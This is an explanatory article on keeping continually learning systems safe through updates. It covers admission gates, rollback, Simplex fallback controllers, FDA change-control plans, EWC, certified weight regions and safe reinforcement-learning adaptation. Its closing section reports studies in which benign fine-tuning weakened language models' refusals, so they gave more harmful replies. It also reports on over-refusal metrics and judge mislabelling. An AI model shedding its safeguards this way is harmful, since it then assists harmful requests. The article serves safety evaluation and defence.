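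Each comparison in the study ended in one of three verdicts: better, worse, or no detectable change. A verdict of no detectable change is weak evidence of safety when the test is small. The main set had 56 scenarios and could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.14 to 0.17. On this set, one method appeared to leave the other planner unharmed, as the updated version scored 0.828 and the original 0.823. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, the updated version scored 0.820 and the original 0.851. All eight updated planners tested on the larger set scored below their originals.

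Engineers can still learn what to try next from an update they reject. PlanTF scored 0.528 before any update and 0.258 after one method had trained it on the groups in sequence. Training on all the groups together brought the score to 0.480, which recovered most of the loss but was still too low to justify replacing the original.

These results come from two planners and one training recipe, and Li and colleagues trained the original PlanTF themselves rather than taking it from a car on the road. Some systems also can't keep their old version permanently. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a system working in the open world will meet new kinds of object and need retraining to handle them.

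### Catching a bad update before or after release

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a gate with a rollback on a simulated two-armed robot that was learning to put a peg in a hole. Each method had four runs of 13 training rounds. In three rounds of each run, the researchers replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights, making 12 damaged updates for each method.

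One group of runs accepted every update. Another used a gate that ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh trials each and accepted the new one if its average reward (a score that credits partial progress) stayed within 10% of the old one's. The rest accepted every update but restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

The gate stopped all 12 damaged updates. Qin and colleagues warn that this was almost certain in advance, because they had added enough noise to make a damaged version lose well over 10%. The actual losses ranged from 16% to 36%, so the result gives little evidence of how the gate would handle a subtler regression.

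The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the updates that nobody had damaged. The rate was zero in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse, but the study did not establish which updates were sound. If all the undamaged updates had been improvements, α in the inequality would be about 0.78.

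Nine of the 12 damaged updates triggered a rollback, and no rollback was triggered without cause. All three misses came in one run, where the detector measured losses of 9.5%, 6% and 13.4%, all within its 15% limit. Because the misses were clustered in this way, the 12 cases are closer to four independent observations than to 12. In a later check with milder damage, one version lost 12.7% on average without triggering a rollback.

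This detector could miss a slow decline. If a skill lost 7% in every round, each new score would be only about 13.5% below the median of the previous three. After ten rounds, the robot would have lost more than half its original reward without triggering a rollback. The farm's occasional retest of the factory version would reveal the decline.

Even when a rollback works, the bad version has already been in service. With rollback, rewards fell by 17.6% on average in the rounds with damaged updates, compared with 14.5% without protection. Recovery took about 0.9 rounds in both cases, because further training repaired the damage in 11 of the 12 unprotected cases. With the gate, rewards did not fall noticeably. Qin and colleagues conclude that the gate should come first, and that rollback should handle whatever gets through.

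### What a rollback restores

Going back to an earlier version of an ordinary program usually restores something known to work. Qin and colleagues note that this is less certain for a learned skill, because the surroundings may have changed since the old version was trained. If the farm has fitted a new camera, last year's sorter may do worse than the faulty new one. If the farm has bought cows, a sorter from before the purchase will call them dogs again. The farm should test the old version on current pictures before needing it in an emergency.

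The settings and records that belong with the old weights should be restored too. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, restoring a skill did not restore its record of past rewards, so the program could later compare the restored skill with a version that was no longer there. The farm would have a similar problem if the faulty sorter had been labelling pictures for the next round of training. Unless someone removed those pictures, the restored sorter might learn the same mistakes.

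An earlier design for the US Navy combined several of these safeguards. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, wanted software that could track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships from camera images, and keep learning as conditions changed. Each of its image classifiers has a stable set of weights and another set that continues to learn. The learning set replaces the stable one only if three conditions hold:

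- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or they are merely worse than the new ones and the operators have chosen to maximise performance.

By default, a classifier that works well enough stays in service even if a better one is available. A monitor also runs a stored test set to detect forgetting. If something is wrong, the monitor can notify people, start retraining or shut the system down. For new images, it relies on signs such as the classifiers' confidence, because it cannot measure accuracy on images that nobody has labelled.

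Goodman and colleagues tested the design on rotated handwritten digits. Retraining maintained accuracy when the rotation changed slowly but made little difference when it changed quickly. In the slow trials, the monitor raised an alarm for the systems that had retrained too little or not at all. The experiments support the basic idea, but rotated digits are very different from pictures of a crowded flight deck.

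### A simpler controller to fall back on

A rollback takes time, and a robot that is rolling toward a dog may have less than a second. The *Simplex architecture* is a design for such cases. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous machinery and for updating controllers while a system runs. It has three parts:

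- The *high-performance controller* does the normal work, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The *safe controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do no more than bring the machine to a halt.
- The *monitor* decides which of the two is in charge.

On the farm, the sorter and path planner would be the high-performance controller, and a braking program would be the safe one. The monitor could use a distance sensor that detects any object, however the sorter labels it. If the monitor relied on those labels and the sorter no longer recognized dogs, the monitor could fail to switch to the braking program when a dog was in the way.

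The hard part is deciding when to switch to the safe controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) stresses that the designer must be able to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Its monitor for autonomous vehicles calculates everywhere the vehicle could be over a short period ahead. If that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach, the safe controller takes over.

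Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, plus 1 metre if the brakes take half a second to respond. The monitor must switch to the braking program while the animal is more than 3 metres away. At 2.5 metres, the robot would hit the animal even if the braking program were perfectly verified. The distance must be larger if the animal may run toward the robot.

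In the traditional design, the safe controller then stays in charge permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to the learned controller and to retrain it after it proposes something dangerous. They applied the method to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the verified controller also acts as a teacher, correcting what the learner has learned. Retraining after a near miss is itself an adaptation, so the farm should repeat its stored tests afterwards. A correction that teaches the robot to avoid dogs might also make it forget how to pass through a gate.

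A safeguard can also look excellent because it prevents the machine from doing anything. Qin and colleagues built a *shield*, which checks each movement and blocks those that break a rule. They first judged it by how many violations it prevented. On five tasks with a single robot arm, it prevented 98% to 100% of violations. On the two-armed task, it prevented 35%, partly because it watched only one arm.

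But with the shield on, the robot completed none of the six tasks. The shield had blocked 75% to 100% of the robot's movements and held it still instead, because someone had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of its workspace. The count of blocked movements made this cause clear. The success rates alone would not have proved it, since the robot also failed every single-arm task with the shield off, and its success rate on the remaining task fell only from 2% to 0%.

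Qin and colleagues suggest two checks that would have exposed the faults in their shield. One is to replay a movement known to be good and confirm that the shield allows it. The other is to confirm that the shield receives the robot's real position, because in the original software it always received zeros. The farm should also record both how much feed the robot delivers and how many animals it hits, because a robot that never leaves the shed hits no animals but delivers no feed.

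### Changes approved in advance

The maker of a medical device sometimes needs a regulator's approval before installing an update. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get approval for a set of future changes when it first submits the device.

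The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain the following parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

Agency staff explained in a webinar on the previous edition, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that every planned change needs its own methods and measures. The assessment has to weigh the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and explain how the testing will reduce the risks. A maker can install a change without a new submission if the plan lists it, the maker follows the stated methods, and the result meets the performance criteria set in advance. If a change misses its criteria, the maker has to assess it under the ordinary rules, which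 in most cases means a new submission.

A plan of this kind is an admission gate that a regulator has inspected beforehand. If the farm's sorter were a medical device, its plan might allow adding new farm animals, require a test on 400 stored pictures, and limit how many dogs the sorter may miss that it used to recognise. Training it to recognise people would fall outside the plan, even if it scored well on the test.

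The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), also expressly covers changes that software makes automatically. A maker can seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, then under the guidance the maker must compare the new device with the version that FDA cleared before any changes under that plan, which guards against gradual decline.

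Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are optional, and few makers use them. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They call this a possible missed opportunity, but they did not identify why makers weren't using the plans.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it and described it in the documents for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

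These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Are the patients research subjects?

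A regulator can approve a plan for updating a system without asking the patients whose data will drive the updates. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue that using a medical system that keeps learning from its patients is research on them. In their view, an ethics board should review this use, and patients would normally have to consent.

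Sparrow and colleagues argue mainly that learning after release is the same process as the original training, which they already regard as research. A patient would usually benefit as much from a system that did not learn from their data, so the learning mainly serves future patients. It also gives manufacturers a reason to encourage the system's use on people with rare conditions, whose data are especially valuable, even when they do not need it. Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only to serve its own user, such as an implant that adjusts to one person's epilepsy.

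Sparrow and colleagues argue that a good gate can reduce the danger but not remove it. They add that risk is not the only issue, because a doctor is supposed to put the patient first, while a researcher also wants to learn something. Even an update that makes the system more accurate can cause errors if doctors still expect it to behave like the old version.

Supporters of *learning healthcare systems*, in which hospitals treat learning as part of ordinary care, have a stronger reply. Sparrow and colleagues cite Faden and others, who argued in 2013 that the amount of oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, not on whether it is called research or treatment. On this view, a system that learns in a separate copy and passes strict checks before each release might need only a light review.

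This reply works best when an update is good for everyone. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a system trained on pooled data from many hospitals may improve on average but get worse for some of the patients who contributed data. A gate could detect this by checking results for each hospital and patient group, but those results would not settle whether the patients' hospital should have used their data without asking them.

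As a compromise, Sparrow and colleagues also suggest letting a limited number of devices keep learning, treating that as research, and then passing the results on to the other devices. This resembles a canary release, except that the patients who go first would have the protections of research subjects.

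## Can an update be restricted so that less depends on tests?

Gates and rollbacks deal with an update after training. Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *DIRA* that repeating a full safety assessment after every retraining is impractical for autonomous machines. Verifying a single self-driving car already takes an unmanageable amount of testing, and taking machines out of service to retrain them gets harder as their number grows.

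Ghobrial and colleagues favour releasing a system once it meets a minimum safety standard and improving it while it works. Onboard software would measure how far new inputs differ from the training data, and other programs would monitor the machine for violations of safety rules or score how far to trust each answer. Retraining would use a method that limits forgetting. They developed only the retraining method, and they leave open how to show that an adapted classifier still meets its safety requirements.

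That argument is about assessing whole vehicles. The farm can run its sorter on 400 stored pictures in minutes, so it has no reason to drop that check. But with only 400 pictures, the check can miss many losses, and restricting what training may change reduces the number of losses that occur.

### Making important weights harder to move

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) discourages training from changing the weights that mattered most for earlier skills. Focal distillation penalises changed answers, whereas EWC penalises changed weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it with this formula:

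loss = loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the earlier training. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and F_i is the weight's importance to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

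*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the importance F_i of a weight as an average squared gradient. For each old example, a program calculates how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the answer. It then squares that number and averages the squares over all the examples.

The toy sorter with two weights shows why this can work. After it learned cats and dogs, its muzzle weight was 1 and its horn weight was 0. None of the old pictures showed horns, so the horn weight had no effect on the old answers and its importance is 0. Training on cows can then move the horn weight to −1 without penalty and leave the muzzle weight at 1. Training on dogs and cows together gave the same result, but EWC needs no dog pictures once it has the importance values. A strong, equal penalty on both weights would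 have kept the horn weight near 0, and the sorter would have kept calling cows dogs.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks. They trained a network on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With an equal penalty on every weight, it remembered more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned new tasks and still remembered the earlier ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in a paper with the same title. They also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

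The protection is far from complete. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. Without EWC, the agent's total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. To find out why, they added random noise to weights that should have had no effect, according to their importance values. The agent's score fell as much as when they disturbed weights with low importance, so some of the weights rated as having no effect did matter.

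One cause of such errors is that a confident network produces small gradients. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that for weights in the final layer, the gradient shrinks as the network's probability for the correct answer approaches 1. If the sorter gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, the gap to 1 is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. At a probability of 0.99, the square is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller. The weights behind the sorter's most confident answers may therefore get the least protection.

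Engineers also calculate the importance values in different ways. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), papers rarely state which method they used, although the choice affects the results. Another limit is that a network of fixed size runs out of capacity as it learns more tasks. For a simplified network under EWC, *NORACL* (2026) derives that the share of each new task the network can store falls as a power law in the number of tasks so far.

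EWC depends on the old data as much as a stored test does. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) compares several ways of reducing forgetting and notes that each method's reference, such as a set of old examples, limits what the method can preserve. If the farm calculates each weight's importance from daytime pictures, EWC does not protect a weight that matters only at dusk.

### Adapting from a hundred pictures

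DIRA, short for Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation, uses EWC to adapt an image classifier to new conditions from a few labelled pictures. The machine stores the original network and its importance values. Each round of retraining starts from that original network, so small losses do not build up.

The program retrains with several combinations of λ and the learning rate (the size of each training step), then picks the version with the best score. Ghobrial and Eder (2023), in *On Self-Supervised Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation*, give the score as

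score = accuracy on the new pictures + 10 × accuracy on stored original pictures

A version with 90% accuracy on the new pictures and 80% on the original ones scores 0.9 + 8.0 = 8.9. One with 70% and 85% scores 9.2, so it is chosen. DIRA thus restricts training and includes a regression test. The accuracy on new pictures is measured on the same pictures that the program trained on, so it is probably too high for every version, but it has little weight in the score.

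Ghobrial and colleagues tested DIRA on standard image sets with 15 kinds of added damage, such as blur, fog and random noise, at the highest severity. They used 100 labelled images for each kind of damage.

| Image set | Accuracy before adapting | Accuracy with DIRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C (10 categories) | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100C (100 categories) | 31.4% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet-C (1,000 categories) | 13.8% | 24.7% |

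On ImageNet-C, the best of three competing methods reached 22.7%. EWC itself helped most when pictures were very scarce. On CIFAR-10C, when fewer than ten pictures were available, ordinary retraining with a suitably small learning rate did worse than DIRA, but it caught up as the number grew.

These scores measure gains on damaged pictures and give little information about what the networks lost on clean ones. An earlier version of the paper tested for such losses on handwritten digits, with accuracy limits of 98%, 95% and 90% to restrict forgetting. With EWC, accuracy on the original digits stayed close to the chosen limit. Without it, accuracy sometimes fell far below the limit, and the network forgot some digits almost completely. Accuracy also dropped on kinds of noisy digits that the system had not yet encountered. Ghobrial and colleagues do not count this as a problem because those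 digits lay outside the system's intended use. By the same reasoning, it would not be a problem if a farm's animal sorter got worse at recognising goats while the farm had none, but the loss would matter if the farm later bought one.

### Keeping old and new skills apart

A stricter method is to keep training from changing the old weights. Engineers can freeze them and add new weights for the new skill, or give each skill its own network. The farm could leave its cat-and-dog sorter alone and train a second sorter for cows and horses. As long as the code and the chip stay the same, the first sorter will give the same answer as before to every possible picture, including those nobody stored. No set of test pictures can establish that. The first sorter will also keep making its old mistakes.

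The guarantee fails if anything that feeds the frozen part changes. Ghobrial and Eder describe *test-time training*, in which a network splits into two branches above a shared trunk. One branch names the object in a picture, and the other estimates the picture's rotation. Adapting the network means training the trunk and the rotation branch while the naming branch stays frozen. The names still change, as the designers intended, because the naming branch receives different input from the trunk.

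Even freezing every weight may not keep a network's answers from changing, because many networks also store averages that they use to rescale signals between layers. NORM, one of DIRA's competitors, adapts a network by recalculating those averages from new pictures. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 13.8% to 22.7%, which shows how much a network's answers can change without further training.

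With two sorters, the farm also needs a way to choose between their answers. Suppose the robot takes whichever answer has the higher score. When a dog walks past, the old sorter labels it "dog" with a score of 0.8, as it did before. The new sorter, which was never trained on dogs, labels it "horse" with a score of 0.9, so the path planner receives "horse". The robot can no longer recognise this dog, even though the old sorter hasn't changed.

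Kirkpatrick and colleagues' game-playing agent had a module that recognised which game was on the screen. Telling the agent the right game instead improved its score only modestly, so the module must have worked fairly well. But Atari games look very different from one another, while telling dogs from horses is the job that the farm has just divided between two sorters. Van de Ven and colleagues' digit experiment suggests how hard recognising the task can be, since their network did far worse when it wasn't told which pair of digits to choose from.

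Other parts of the robot can also change the result. If someone retrains the planner to drive faster, the frozen sorter will get blurrier pictures. If both sorters have to share one small chip, the right answer may arrive too late. Because the old sorter is frozen, the farm can use a checksum instead of testing that sorter on its own. The farm still has to run the dog pictures through both sorters together and drive the robot past a model dog.

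### Proving a limit in advance

EWC still lets a weight change if the new task pulls on it hard enough, while freezing doesn't let the old weights change at all. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how far the weights can move before a chosen property might fail, then keep all later training inside that region, which they call a *locally invariant domain*.

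In the experiments, the property is a minimum accuracy on the old task. The definition is demanding because the property must hold after an update on any new data, even data chosen to do harm. The definition sets no requirement for the new task, so an update that changes no weights satisfies it if the starting version has the property.

The region is a box, so each weight has its own lower and upper limit. For the toy sorter, the muzzle weight might range from 0.7 to 1.3 and the horn weight from −1 to 1. A dog has a muzzle and no horns, so it scores between 0.7 and 1.3, always above the threshold of 0.6. A cat always scores 0. Every sorter in the box therefore gets both animals right.

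Ordinary training on cows would move the weights to 0.5 and −0.5. That would put the muzzle weight outside the box, so the program resets it to the nearest limit, 0.7. The dog then scores 0.7 and the cow scores 0.2, and both answers are correct. This resetting, called *projection*, works with any training method because it needs only the proposed weights.

For a real network, the program calculates the lower and upper limits layer by layer. This is called *interval bound propagation*. The last layer gives each category a lowest and a highest possible score. A picture counts as safe if the correct category's lowest score is higher than the highest score of every other category. The share of safe pictures is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on that set, whichever weights in the box training ends with.

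To find a large box, the program alternates between widening the limits and increasing a penalty when the guarantee falls too low. Accuracy changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead, and the program calculates the true minimum accuracy at the end. The largest box was not the most useful, because the search gained size mainly by freeing weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search.

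A few examples of the next task help decide which weights to leave free. In one experiment with digits, using them raised average accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73%. Badly chosen examples would make learning harder but would not weaken the guarantee.

### Which pictures the proof covers

The calculation is exact only for the pictures that went into it. To extend the guarantee to other pictures of the same kind, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a margin for chance:

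margin = √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

N is the number of pictures and β is the accepted risk of error. With the farm's 400 pictures and a 5% risk, the margin is about 6 points. If every sorter in the box gets at least 90% of those pictures right, the farm can claim about 84% accuracy on similar pictures. As with ordinary tests, the pictures must be independent and come from the same conditions, and the final calculation should use pictures that were not used to fit the box.

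The proof has a large advantage over a stored test because it covers every version inside the certified box at once. The gates of Ma and Wu and of Renggli and colleagues needed more evidence as the number of versions grew, but the farm could retrain a hundred times within the box without needing more.

The experiments were small. For handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network, but it had only two convolutional layers of eight channels each and a final layer. When they taught it two digits at a time, its accuracy was competitive with that of EWC and other methods. In the harder versions of the experiment, its accuracy still declined as tasks were added. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

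For colour photographs, they trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on the first task and then certified and updated only its last part. They also took frozen text representations from language models and certified a single layer on top, first for detecting hate speech and then for judging the sentiment of reviews and posts in several languages. The updated classifiers sometimes did slightly worse on the new data than unrestricted ones, but they usually kept much higher accuracy than was guaranteed.

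Depth is the main obstacle because each layer widens the range of possible scores. In a deep network, the limits on the early weights must be so tight that those weights hardly move. The larger experiments combined proof with freezing some of the weights.

### Proving that an agent avoids known dangers

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and reward. An engineer supplies a rule that marks which actions are unsafe in which situations. The program then computes a box of weights within which the agent's preferred action is safe in every situation that has an unsafe action. The method needs no margin for chance because the rule covers every situation, which is possible only in a small, finite world.

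One of their worlds is a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares that the agent must cross without falling into a hole. After learning one lake, the agent trained on a second with holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Safe attempts on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 60% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% |

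In the other world, the agent collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones. After ordinary training or EWC, it still avoided every poisoned apple when it ran through the old grid. But on average, it would have chosen an unsafe action in about 7% of the situations where one was possible. Its usual route did not pass through those situations, so a test run would have missed the loss of safety.

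### What the written condition leaves out

The certified agent never took a poisoned apple, but its reward on the old grid fell from 1.96 to 0.91 because it no longer collected many of the good ones. The guarantee still held, since the rule covered only poisoned apples. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the safe region may contain no version of the agent that can complete the task.

The farm could make a similar mistake with its sorter. A guarantee of 90% on 400 pictures allows 40 errors, and all 40 could be dogs. The sorter would then miss one dog in five and still meet the guarantee. The farm could certify a separate minimum for dogs, but it has to set that minimum before computing the box. It also has to label the pictures correctly, because a proof based on a mislabelled picture treats the wrong answer as correct.

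Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues hope that a company could one day let its customers fine-tune a language model inside a box that preserves its safeguards. Their mathematics also works with scores other than accuracy, as long as they have an upper and a lower limit. For a language model's safeguards, someone would first have to define a score that separates harmful replies from harmless ones and collect cases to calculate it on.

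## Does safe behaviour survive an update, and do tests notice?

Engineers usually test a language model's safeguards with a fixed list of harmful requests. They send each request to the model and have a second model judge whether the reply is harmful. After an update, they repeat the test and compare the results.

Suppose the farm has a language model that answers workers' questions. It should explain how to treat a sheep for worms but refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog. The farm then fine-tunes the model on thousands of old feed orders so that it can fill in order forms. The orders contain nothing harmful, but the farm needs to know whether the model will still refuse to help with the poisoning.

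SORRY-Bench, a public test collection, has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as insults, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. Its developers trained a language model to judge replies, using 2,640 pairs of requests and replies that people had labelled. The judge returns 1 if a reply gives real help with the request and 0 if it doesn't. The share of 1s is the *compliance rate*, so a lower rate is better. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge's agreement with people was 81%, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

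The judge is the test oracle here. Unlike the farm's pictures of dogs, the model's replies can't be labelled in advance. The judge has to assess new text every time, so it can make new mistakes after every update.

An assistant could achieve a perfect compliance rate of zero on harmful requests by refusing every request. Testers therefore also use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill the worms in a lamb. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of these harmless requests that the assistant refuses.

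### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. According to Fraser and colleagues, both models then gave more harmful replies on average. Other researchers found the same effect after training Llama 2 on school maths problems. Training on insecure code can even make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, but these collections contained no such material.

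The damage could come from the new material or from running the training procedure again. Fraser and colleagues separated these causes by having a small Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then training it on those answers. Its compliance rate was much lower than after training on human-written answers. The questions and procedure were the same, so most of the damage came from the content or style of the new answers.

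Refusals may be so fragile because safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A reply that begins "I can't help with that" will probably continue as a refusal. The feed orders contain no such openings, so training on them could easily change how the assistant begins its replies.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, examined what happens when one update follows another. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn, in all six possible orders: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tested each model on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection.

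Both models ended up less safe than they began, whatever the order of the updates. Mistral gave harmful replies to 52.1% of the requests before the updates and to 68.7% on average after them. Llama's rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5%.

The result depended heavily on the order of the updates. When Llama learned the science questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4%. When it learned them last, it finished at 47.7% on average. So even if three updates each pass a test on a separate copy of the original assistant, the farm can't assume they are safe together.

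Comparing each version only with the one before would also mislead the farm. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% at the last update but was still above the original model's 52.1%.

### The same update can get different scores

Fraser and colleagues measured how much luck affects these results. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from each of the two instruction collections. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a version after each *epoch*, one full pass through the training data. Including the runs on self-written answers, they saved 150 versions.

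Fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised the compliance rate substantially in every case, but the amount varied. The widest gap came after four epochs of training Llama on Dolly, when the rate was 73% or 82% depending on the seed. On 440 requests, that is a difference of about 40 harmful replies between copies that differed only in their seed. A researcher testing a new safeguard on one copy could easily have mistaken that gap for the safeguard's effect.

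Adding requests to the list would measure one copy more precisely, but it would not show how the next copy will turn out. To judge a training method, researchers have to train and test several copies. The farm has an easier task because it can test the one copy of its assistant that it will install.

Scores also depend on the *temperature*, which sets how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, it always chooses the most likely word. At 0.7, repeating the test on an unchanged model gave different results, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Llama's average compliance rate was higher at 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral's showed no clear difference. The farm should test its assistant more than once at the temperature it will use, because it may underestimate the harm if it tests at zero and then runs the assistant at 0.7.

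The compliance rate also counts a mildly rude message and a vicious one the same. Fraser and colleagues therefore scored replies to hate-speech requests with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Mistral's replies became more toxic after training on Dolly. Their average score was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some replies were extremely toxic. Llama complied more often after the same training, but the toxicity of its replies changed much less.

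### Safety can fall and then partly recover

If results vary this much with the training settings, researchers need a reason to choose particular settings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first find the settings that teach the new task well, as a real user would, and then measure safety.

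They fine-tuned two Llama models, with about 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, with about 4 and 8 billion. Names such as Llama-8B give the family and the size in billions of weights. They trained each model separately on five datasets, with four combinations of settings, for five epochs.

The training method was *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The added weights alter the signals inside the original model, so they can still change its old answers.

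Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check:

- GSM8k, school maths problems
- Science10k, science questions with written reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions, which the model answers with one letter
- BoolQ, true-or-false questions about a short text

The fifth was Alpaca. For the safety test, Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's judge assessed whether the reply complied with the request.

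The models generally became less safe during the first one or two epochs and then improved, according to Llama Guard's labels. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models were about as safe as the originals. Qwen-4B, which had started as the least safe, was safer than before. Only Llama-1B became less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know what causes the recovery.

Accuracy on the new task usually kept rising until the fifth epoch, so a team that picks the most accurate version will often pick one whose safety has recovered. A team that stops after one epoch to save money may release the model when it is least safe. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, before fine-tuning and for the most accurate version on each dataset.

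| Model | Before | Maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Most of the changes are small, and several are improvements. The exceptions are the two Qwen models trained on multiple-choice school science questions, which changed a lot and appear to have become dangerous.

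### When the judge misreads the reply

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that these models had learned to answer almost everything, including the safety questions, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of the letters unsafe, probably because it had not been trained on conversations like these. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help hiding evidence of a killing, and the judge labelled that unsafe too.

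The farm should count nonsense replies separately from refusals and harmful help. A single-letter reply gives a murderer no help, so counting it as harmful is a mistake. Counting it as a healthy refusal would also be misleading, because the model has lost the ability to hold a conversation. A one-word answer is sometimes harmful, though, such as "True" when someone asks whether women are less intelligent than men.

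*Perplexity* can help find them. It measures how unexpected a text is to another language model, and it is high for text that makes little sense. The versions of Qwen-4B whose replies had higher perplexity tended to get more unsafe labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety, and suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the new task. For the farm's assistant, that could mean asking it to fill in an order for a banned pesticide.

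Judges can also disagree about coherent replies. A model asked for an insult may write a mild joke, which complies with the request but does little harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared their two judges, one for harm and one for compliance, on models trained on Alpaca, whose longer answers made nonsense replies unlikely. Replies were generally rated compliant more often than harmful. The judges rated Llama-1B's replies as less harmful but more compliant after the fifth epoch than after the first.

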